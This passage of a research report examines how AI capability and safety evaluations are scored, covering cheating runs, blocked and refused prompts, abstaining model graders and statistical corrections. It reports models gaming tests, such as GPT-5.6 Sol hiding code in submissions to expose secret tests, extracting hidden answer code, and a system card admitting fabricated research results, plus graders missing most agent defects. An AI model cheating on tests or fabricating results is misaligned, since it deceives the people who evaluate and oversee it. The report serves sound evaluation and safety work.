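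A task can be faulty even if its reference solution passes. For example, the environment may lack a tool that the reference solution does not need. Reflection therefore also ran models on the tasks and discarded any task that a strong model failed in every attempt. It acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. Discarding solvable tasks does little harm in training, because a model learns little from a task it never passes. In a dangerous-capability test, however, the same filter would remove the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. An evaluator should keep a task that every model fails if the reference solution works and experts agree that the instructions are clear.

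Evaluators also need a rule for runs that end without an answer. In one of Reflection's biology tests, a computational design task, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed runs. Reflection excluded two more runs that reached the time limit after the model had repeatedly called a tool with incorrect arguments. This gave a score of 82%. Counting the two runs as failures would have given 77%.

Excluding runs makes sense when the environment crashes, but here the model seems to have caused the problem. Exclusion does give the higher score, though, which is the cautious one when the purpose is to rule out a danger. Reflection published the number of completed runs, so readers can calculate the score with or without the excluded runs.

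When the security company Endor Labs tested whether Claude Fable 5 writes secure code, it counted timeouts against the model. The model's long reasoning led to more timeouts than the company had seen with any other combination of model and agent software. Counting timeouts this way is reasonable for a buyer who needs code within a fixed time, but it would be a mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a patient attacker could let the model keep working.

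### Cheating and METR's time horizons

Models sometimes pass a task in a way its designers did not intend. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

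METR normally counts cheating as failure. Its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon each rest on a different assumption about the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have completed the task honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
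| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have completed the task honestly, or any route to the answer counts |

The estimates differ so much because METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model passes eight of ten 4-hour tasks, five of ten 11-hour tasks and two of ten 30-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If the model cheated in three of the failed 11-hour attempts and five of the failed 30-hour attempts, counting those attempts as successes raises the results to eight and seven out of ten. The success rate is then above 50% even on the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the task lengths tested.

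A test with few long tasks is especially sensitive to such changes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, although the best models' time horizons were in that range for much of 2025. One broken task among 14 changes the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. METR later added tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR also corrected an error in its statistical modeling, so faulty items are not the only source of revisions to its results.

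Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not use any of its three estimates to conclude that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so how it scored the cheating did not affect that conclusion. METR did rely partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication.

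METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore state the rules more clearly, close the loopholes and run the tasks again to see whether the model can complete them without cheating. This is slower than rescoring, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess.

Counting cheating as failure is harder to defend in a cybersecurity test. A model that breaks into a protected part of the test environment has demonstrated a hacking skill, even if the task was meant to measure a different one. The evaluator could fail the run on the intended task and report the break-in as separate evidence of danger. A memorized answer deserves less weight because it shows little about whether the model could fix a new flaw. Endor Labs confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 38 of 200 tasks, and in nearly all of them the model remembered published fixes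 from its training data.

### Blocked prompts on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, safeguards on Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 prevented independent evaluators from completing their tests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked each prompt for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Evaluators who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, unless they chose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

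As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports, the evaluators scored the blocked prompts in different ways.

| Test | Count as failures | Leave out | Accept the weaker model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 55.56% | Not given | 93.18% |
| Vals Index, a wider set of tests | 74.92% | Not given | 75.14% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Not given | 22.8% | 22.0% |
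| Humanity's Last Exam, run by Artificial Analysis | Not given | Not given | 53% |

Counting blocked prompts as failures measures what a user gets from Fable 5 alone. This scoring method moved the model from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The safeguards must have blocked at least 38% of the questions to cause that drop. If they blocked 40%, Fable 5 correctly answered about 93% of the questions that weren't blocked, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 94% of the blocked ones. The low score therefore reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. The Vals Index score hardly changed because few of its questions triggered the safeguards.

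A score that accepts the weaker model's answers measures the service a customer receives. A company deciding whether to buy access would probably want this score, but the score mixes the abilities of two models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the safeguards blocked 9% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 answered those correctly at roughly its usual rate, it contributed about four of the 53 points.

Leaving out blocked prompts measures Fable 5 on the work that its safeguards allow. Agents' Last Exam compared it with other models on the tasks it had completed itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. On the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. However, the two pass rates average 22.0% only if Opus 4.8 handled about 15% of tasks, so the 35% may reflect a different way of counting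 refusals.

An evaluator could also mix the two models' results without noticing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

Some evaluators of biology models exclude refusals as a general rule. LatchBio calculates pass rates only from attempts it can grade, reasoning that a model can demonstrate an ability only on questions it attempts. This fairly describes what the score measures, but two models that refuse different questions are then graded on different sets of questions. IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK*, a biology leaderboard, leaves out Claude models altogether because they refused a substantial share of the questions. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it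 keep prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

Scores with safeguards can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that by August the company was sending flagged biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic also says on a help page that it has kept revising the safeguards since launch to block fewer harmless requests. A combined score from June therefore no longer describes the service users receive.

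### Refusals when the safeguards are off

These scores don't show whether Fable 5 would be dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question, and those are the questions that matter most in a danger test. Evaluators therefore need access to a model without its usual protections. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards and training against harmful requests.

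A model may still refuse questions when the outside filters are off. SecureBio therefore reports one score that counts refusals as zero and another, called refusal-corrected, that leaves them out. The refusal-corrected score can rest on very few questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion to VCT, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The few questions Claude Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest.

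Leaving out runs with refusals can also hide an ability. On a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then offered an alternative that met part of the request. In some runs it completed the task after refusing. SecureBio's corrected score excludes these runs even when the answer earned marks. On several tasks, the uncorrected score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so some of the marks must have come from runs with one. A person seeking harmful help would benefit from those answers too, so an evaluator should grade what the model did as well as whether it refused.

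On VCT and two similar tests, Reflection counts refusals as wrong answers and does not report how many there were. Readers therefore cannot tell from Beam's scores whether the model lacked the knowledge or was unwilling to give it. The difference matters for a company trying to rule out a danger, because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

### What developers disclose

Readers can judge whether a correction affected a safety decision only if the developer explains the rule behind it and reports the scores with and without the correction. Recent evaluations vary in how much of this information they include.

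| Evaluation | Change or exclusion | Reason or rule given | Both scores given |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Different treatments of cheating | Yes | Yes |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Refusals left out | Yes | Yes, on agent tasks |
| Reflection on Beam | A symbol removed from answers before grading | Yes | No |
| Reflection on Beam | Unfinished runs left out | Yes | No, but readers can calculate the other score on the design task |
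| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.5 | A chart of test scores replaced | Yes | No |

The prompt in Reflection's testing software specified the answer format "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign along with their choices, which caused the software to treat clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign from every model's answers to avoid underestimating what the models could do. The correction was sound, but the size of its effect is unknown. It is unlikely to have changed the broad finding on VCT, where Beam's score was more than twice the experts'.

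Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, begins with a dated list of changes. In November 2025, the company replaced a chart for ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, because the original showed scores on the public questions instead of a semi-private set. Anthropic also corrected its description of the training data for that test. Neither change seems to have affected a safety threshold, since the test appears among the card's general capability results.

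A faulty item could have mattered more in the same card's autonomy tests. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out needing its next level of protections, ASL-4, and Claude Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" them. The tests included difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which OpenAI later found at least 16% of tasks faulty. Because the model scored so close to the thresholds, a few false fails could have determined whether it reached them.

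The final decision was less sensitive to such errors because Anthropic also used other evidence. It surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also combined the best scores from all the versions it had tested during training, which raises the measured ability and so makes a missed danger less likely. But the survey relied on the opinions of a small group of the company's own staff, which may be biased, instead of a test with faulty items.

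In 2026, Anthropic expressed doubts about an entire test on which a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. In the model's system card, Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. Simulation is a good reason for caution, since real people may react differently, but saturation is a weaker reason to discount a high score, because models that max out a test may be further above the threshold than their scores show.

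According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". That sentence alone does not show how many scores the cheating affected or how OpenAI counted those runs.

Earlier system cards often gave too little information for outsiders to check the scoring. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological-risk evaluations of eight developers. Public benchmarks, for which readers can usually see sample questions, made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The developers described many of the other evaluations only briefly. In one of Anthropic's trials, for instance, people without AI help scored 25%, and the company set a danger threshold at five times that baseline. The threshold would be 125% on an ordinary percentage scale, but the card did not explain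 what range the scores could take.

Developers have a good reason to keep dangerous questions secret, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the gaps in reporting, since publishing the range of a score would not help an attacker. Publishing the number of items removed would not help one either. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer found no faults, removed faulty items without saying so, or never checked.

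## Should a model grader be allowed to abstain?

A model grader that must choose pass or fail will guess on responses it cannot judge reliably. If it can abstain, the verdicts it gives are usually more accurate, but some responses, often the difficult ones, get no verdict. The evaluator then has to decide how low the grader's confidence must be before it abstains, and how to count the undecided responses.

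In 1970 C. K. Chow gave a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should abstain and leave a character to a person. If a mistake is five times as bad as a human check, the machine should guess only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. The rule needs accurate probabilities, which model graders often fail to provide. Newer methods therefore test the grader against human labels to find out how far to trust its confidence.

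### Setting the threshold

In selective evaluation, a grader judges each response and assigns its verdict a confidence score between 0 and 1. It gives the verdict if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. To set the threshold, the evaluator chooses a tolerable error rate, α, and collects a calibration set of responses that people have judged. For each possible threshold, the evaluator then counts how many verdicts the grader would give and how many of those would differ from the human labels.

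Suppose the calibration set has 500 responses and α is 10%.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Upper bound on the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.1% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the error rate is 9%, which is below α, but the grader may have been lucky with these 400 responses. The upper bound on the error rate allows for this. It is 11.1%, which exceeds α, because if the true error rate were any higher, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than 10% of the time. The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds α. This gives a threshold of 0.8 and a coverage of 60%, since the grader decides 300 of the 500 responses.

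The result is a guarantee of the form

P(the verdict matches the human label, given that the grader gives one) ≥ 1 − α.

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the calibration set was misleading (10% in this example).

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually the error rate too. The coverage an evaluator gets for a given α depends on how well the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, a stricter threshold would discard right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, and the error rate would not fall.

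### Escalating to a stronger grader

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this method to model graders that pick the better of two responses, and found that the usual confidence scores were far too high. When GPT-4-turbo compared chatbot answers, the probability it assigned to its choice differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

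They replaced these scores with a method called Simulated Annotators. It prompts the grader five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, the confidence score is low. This reduced the average gap to about 10 points.

To save money, Jung and colleagues also arranged three graders from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B, a small model, judged each pair first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. The system abstained only if all three were unsure. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on 500 human-labeled pairs and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

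| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

With δ at 10%, about 90% of runs should meet the target, and they did. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. Simpler ways of choosing a threshold met the target much less often. Taking GPT-4-turbo's stated probabilities at face value and accepting anything above 0.85 gave 95% coverage but met the target in only 0.1% of runs. Calibrating GPT-4-turbo without the safety margin of an upper bound met the target in 54% of runs.

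On the chatbot comparisons, the full system, with five simulations per grader, cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. Using one simulation per grader made it about a third cheaper than GPT-4-turbo and reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the system abstained on pairs that people find hard. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer for pairs on which the system abstained, compared with 90% for the others. Annotators disagreed more about the pairs it abstained on, but most still chose the same answer, so human reviewers could have settled many of them.

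### Searching the web before abstaining

A grader may be unsure only because it lacks a fact. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a study from August, tested graders that look for the missing fact before they abstain. The grader sees a factual question and a model's answer, without an answer key, and replies "True" or "False". If it gives "True" a probability *p*, its uncertainty is

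U = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero when the grader is certain either way and largest when *p* is one half. If U is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. If not, it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again, with a separate threshold for the new verdict. It abstains if the grader is still too uncertain, and flags the answer for human review, a step the study did not carry out.

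Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The table gives the coverage when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, graded its own answers.

| Error rate allowed | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 87% | 2% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 100% | 24% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 74% |

The measured error rates stayed within the limits on average. But an evaluator who can accept only one wrong verdict in 20 would get almost no verdicts on three of the four sets. The grader also decided a smaller share of the answers when they came from a stronger model. With 20% error allowed, it decided all of Qwen3-8B's PopQA answers but only 48% of Llama-3.1-70B's. A new model with unusual abilities could therefore leave an evaluator with many undecided responses when verdicts are most needed.

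The second prompt greatly increased coverage, from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA with 20% error allowed. In the paper's control experiment, the same prompt without search results reached 57%, so only the remaining 17 points clearly depended on the retrieved evidence, although the paper credits that evidence for the increase. Asking the grader only whether its original verdict was correct gave 7%.

The guarantee in this study relies on an upper bound that is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched through many pairs and chose the one with the highest coverage. Trying more pairs makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. With 20% error allowed, a strict correction for the search cuts coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They consider this correction much too severe because neighboring thresholds accept nearly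 the same answers, and the measured errors support their view. Still, the high coverage figures are backed by test results, not by the full guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* avoids the problem for a single grader by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that new responses resemble those in the calibration set. Changing the task, the grader or the model being tested can make this false, and Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating after any such change. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of chatbots, tested on responses from another, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs, but both groups were answering similar requests from the same dataset. A dangerous-capability evaluation may involve a model that gives correct answers of a kind no earlier model gave.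 An evaluator cannot calibrate a grader on such answers until some exist and experts have judged them.

The guarantees also treat the human labels as correct. Jung and colleagues used the majority label where they had several labels and the only label where they had one. If the labelers share a misconception and the grader's verdict reflects it, that verdict counts as correct. People also need to label the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products exist in a catalog, the labeling form displayed the grader's verdict. The paper acknowledges that seeing the verdict draws people toward it.

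For its main results, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* took its labels from another small model instead of from humans. That model compared each answer with a reference answer, so any faulty keys in the question sets became faulty labels. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact text match with the reference instead, one grader's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 56% to zero with 15% error allowed. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so it can make a good grader abstain by counting its correct verdicts on those answers as errors.

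Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all verdicts. Suppose a grader makes 13 mistakes in 650 verdicts on routine responses and 20 in 50 verdicts on advanced ones. Its overall error rate is 4.7%, within a 5% limit, although 40% of its verdicts on advanced responses are wrong.

An overall limit on mistakes also counts missing a harmful response the same as flagging a harmless one. If harmful responses are rare, a grader can miss all of them and still meet the limit, so a safety evaluator needs a separate limit on the share of harmful responses the grader misses.

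### Counting the undecided responses

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 chatbot responses for harmful content. It correctly judges 700, of which 21 are harmful, and abstains on the other 300, of which 60 are harmful. The true rate of harmful responses is 81 in 1,000, or 8.1%.

| Treatment of the 300 undecided responses | Harmful rate reported | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.0% | 0 |
| Count them as harmful | 32.1% | 0 |
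| Report the full range | 2.1% to 32.1% | 0 |
| Send all of them to people | 8.1% | 300 |
| Send a random 100 to people | About 8%, give or take 2 points | 100 |

Dropping the undecided responses amounts to assuming that 3% of them are harmful, like the rest, when 20% are. As a result, the reported rate is less than half the true one. This could easily happen in practice, since a request near the line between harmful and harmless is more likely both to produce a harmful response and to make the grader abstain.

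Counting every abstention as harmful is cautious, but 240 of the 321 responses in the resulting total are harmless, so the figure mostly measures how often the grader was unsure. The range works like the worst-case bounds for faulty items. If the developer's limit is 5%, the developer cannot tell from the range whether the chatbot meets it.

If people check all 300 responses correctly, the evaluator gets the exact rate. A random sample of 100 would usually be enough here to show that the rate is above 5%, since an estimate of 8% with a margin of two points is clearly higher. An evaluator with no money for human review should report the range and the coverage, not 3% alone.

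Dropping abstentions can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the grader judges 900 responses from a second chatbot, of which 54 are harmful, and abstains on the other 100, of which 10 are harmful. With abstentions dropped, the second chatbot appears twice as harmful as the first, at 6% against 3%. Its true rate is 6.4%, lower than the first chatbot's 8.1%.

### The case for forced verdicts

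Requiring the grader to give a verdict on every response avoids that kind of reversal, because both chatbots are scored on the same requests. It also prevents a developer from gaining when its model's worst responses are too vague or convoluted for the grader to judge, as it would if undecided responses were left out of the score.

A forced guess also contains some information. Suppose the grader, when forced, correctly judges three quarters of the 300 difficult responses, with the same accuracy on harmful and harmless ones. It flags 45 of the 60 harmful responses and wrongly flags 60 of the 240 harmless ones. Adding the 21 it was sure of gives 126 harmful responses, or 12.6%. This overestimates the true rate by almost as much as 3% underestimates it, but an evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the estimate.

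The individual verdicts remain unreliable. Of the 105 difficult responses the grader flagged, only 45 are harmful, so a website that deleted all 105 would mostly delete harmless text. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave the overall rate close to correct. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but its reported rate was only four points too low. Forced verdicts are therefore better for estimating a rate than for deciding what to do with a particular response.

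### Correcting the rate

The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *q*₁ be the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, *q*₀ the share of harmless responses that it clears, and *θ* the true harmful rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the rate the grader reports will on average be

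*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*).

The first term is the harmful responses it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The grader reports 105 of the 300 difficult responses, or 35%, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.75. The corrected rate is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 20%, which matches the true figure of 60 responses.

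The same formula works for test scores, with correct answers in place of harmful responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. This grader overrates any model whose true score is below 75% and underrates any model above that. A model that is right 40% of the time would score 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. Underrating a strong model could hide a dangerous ability.

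The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's error rates. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure this grader's errors, and the grader then marks an unlimited number of answers from the 40% model. The corrected score still has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Lee and colleagues' strategy is to label more of whichever kind of answer adds more uncertainty, which reduces the margin to about nine points. But if people marked 200 random answers from the model themselves, the margin would be about seven points without a grader.

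The grader would save work if it were more accurate, or if the evaluator reused the same 200 labels for many models. Reuse requires the grader to have the same error rates on every model's answers, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. A new model may write more persuasive wrong answers. If the grader passes 45% of them instead of 30%, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 63% before correction and 55% after it.

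The correction can also fail when the outcome is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs of peer-review comments to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognized similar comments, then applied the error rates to 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs, so if it matches 3.2% of pairs or fewer, the corrected estimate is zero. For one catalog in the product-recommendation study, the calibration data contained only three examples of a product that was not in the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

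Another approach is to build the grader's error rates into the estimate from the start. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this and allows the rates to differ between groups of responses. This would help when a grader is reliable on routine answers but poor on advanced ones, though the evaluator needs labels from each group.

### How many human labels a grader can save

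Prediction-powered inference measures the grader's error on the new model's own responses instead of reusing error rates from another model. People check a random sample of those responses, and the evaluator measures how far the grader's pass rate on the sample is from theirs. Suppose the grader passes 54% of 10,000 responses. On a random 200 of them, it passes 55%, while people pass 41%. The grader's pass rate is 14 percentage points too high on the sample, so the model's estimated pass rate is 54% minus 14 points, or 40%.

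A refined version gives the grader's verdicts more weight the more closely they follow the human ones. If the grader's verdicts are useless, the estimate uses only the human sample, so a bad grader adds expense but doesn't make the estimate worse.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labeling such methods can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, and grader verdicts are unlimited, then *n* human labels are worth

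*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without a grader. For Lee and colleagues' example grader and the 40% model, *ρ*² is about 0.35. The 200 human labels are then worth about 307, and the margin shrinks from seven points to five and a half.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can more than double the value of the human labels. In their experiments, the gain was more than twofold only when leading models graded much weaker ones. This seriously limits evaluators of new frontier models, who may have only older or weaker models as graders. The limit matters less when the grader has a reliable answer key, since comparing an answer with the key can be much easier than working out the answer.

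A grader can agree with people on most responses and still have a large bias. If it agrees with them on 90% of responses, all its mistakes may be in one direction, making a model's score 10 points too high or too low. Two models' scores would need to be more than 20 points apart for an evaluator to be sure which did better, because one score could be too high and the other too low.

A weak grader can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader judges yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it grades correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some the grader gets wrong. Those extra correct answers are marked wrong, so better models get lower scores. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which has 79% accuracy on MMLU, as the key, and the order of ten leading models was badly scrambled.

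### Confident mistakes

Abstention removes only the errors that a grader makes with low confidence. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, a grader described the flag of Chad as a solid green rectangle, then changed its verdict after a web search turned up Libya's former flag. Their system runs the search only if the grader's probabilities indicate enough uncertainty, so a wrong verdict given with high confidence would stand.

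*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the defects, and it reported none in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction could not fix that batch's estimate, because it turns a reported rate of zero into a corrected rate of zero or less.

Some mistakes follow a pattern that many graders share. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases and found that even strong ones remain prone to several. A common bias is toward longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the grader's own comparisons cannot reveal how large such a bias is. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the grader may favor length, and more verdicts from the same grader cannot distinguish between these explanations. A few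 trusted human labels can test which one is right.

For this reason, people should check a random sample of the grader's confident verdicts as well as its abstentions. Suppose that in the 1,000-response example the grader had also wrongly cleared 14 harmful responses. People who checked a random 100 of the cleared responses would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 14, but they would find none if they checked only the abstentions.

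An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both abstention and forced verdicts by having the grader record a forced verdict and a confidence score for every response. The evaluator can then use the confidence scores to choose which responses people should check, and the verdicts to estimate the overall rate and compare models. This works only if people also check some responses with high confidence scores.

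### Is the response hard to judge, or is the item faulty?

When a grader abstains with only "Unknown", that label doesn't show whether the grader lacked knowledge, the response was unclear, or the item was ill-posed. A better grader or a human expert can resolve the first two problems, but a faulty item needs to be repaired, relabeled or voided, and the verdicts on every other model's responses to it may also be wrong.

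Low confidence is also a poor way to detect wrong keys. In the carriage-hire question that Land and Bikel found, the key was $75 and all the leading reasoning models answered $105. A grader told to compare answers with the key will fail that response with high confidence, because the two numbers plainly differ. A grader without the key might detect the ambiguity, but it would also have to solve the problem itself.

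Neither abstention study measured how often graders abstained on faulty items. Jung and colleagues showed that their system abstained more on pairs that people disagreed about, but people can also disagree about a sound item. The closest evidence is a short error analysis in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Some of the mistakes that remained after a web search involved ambiguous questions that led to irrelevant results. Others involved answers that the labeling model had marked wrong even though they were close in meaning to the reference. Badshah and colleagues report that the system abstained on many of the difficult cases, but they give no counts, and the system did not output a reason when it abstained.

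Models can identify faulty items when asked to. Wang and colleagues' auditing agent found most of the task faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had decided to fix. Grading instructions may suppress this ability. GPT-5 mini, told to trust the answer key, marked GPT-5 wrong for correctly reporting that some Omni-MATH problems lacked necessary information.

An evaluator could therefore let the grader answer either "I cannot judge this response" or "this item or its key appears faulty", and require a reason for the second. To test whether these fault reports are reliable, the evaluator could mix items with known faults, such as the 247 problems set aside from Omni-MATH, with sound ones and count both the missed faults and the false alarms. Until a particular grader has been tested this way, its reports are a good enough reason to have a person review an item but not to void it, because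 a grader that is wrong about a difficult subject may report a sound item as faulty.

### The RAND biology grader

RAND, a research organization, made an early attempt to use a model grader for dangerous capabilities. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. Because expert grading is slow and expensive, they used an "autograder" to score the instructions against a rubric. Preliminary checks suggested that the autograder matched human experts, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study and noted that their rubrics still had problems with clarity and with the order of steps.

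RAND's follow-up, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), includes a set of 48 biology questions, each with a list of one to 22 things that a good answer should contain. Three biologists with doctorates graded the answers, and the study treated their average score as correct. The best autograder, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric, was off by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for three people with little training in biology. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, the autograder's advantage shrank to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The autograder was also more than a thousand times cheaper.

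An average error of 12% would be tolerable for ranking models whose scores are far apart. It is too large for a test with a fixed danger threshold if the errors mostly go in one direction, and an average of absolute errors doesn't show whether they do. The expert grades also cover only answers by Mistral-7B, a small model. A more capable model may give a correct answer that the rubric doesn't cover, so the error on its answers could be higher or lower than 12%.

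Dev and colleagues suggest that wrong labels, ambiguous questions or missing information may prevent their datasets from showing further improvement. If so, part of the 12% would remain even with a perfect grader. The autograder had to score every answer, so the results do not show which questions had these problems.

The rubrics would make partial abstention easy. Dev and colleagues also had the autograder check each required element separately, which cut the error of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26% to 16%. Such a grader could abstain on one unclear element and still score the others. If an answer contains six of ten elements, lacks three, and the grader cannot judge the last, the score is between 60% and 70%, and an expert has to check only that one element. If the grader abstains on the same element for many different models, that part of the rubric probably needs rewriting.

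## Which rules keep corrections from favouring a wanted result?

A developer benefits from a high benchmark score when advertising a model, but may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one can lead to restrictions and extra safety work. A developer that chooses which items to question after seeing the results can push the score in either direction, even if every fault it corrects is real.

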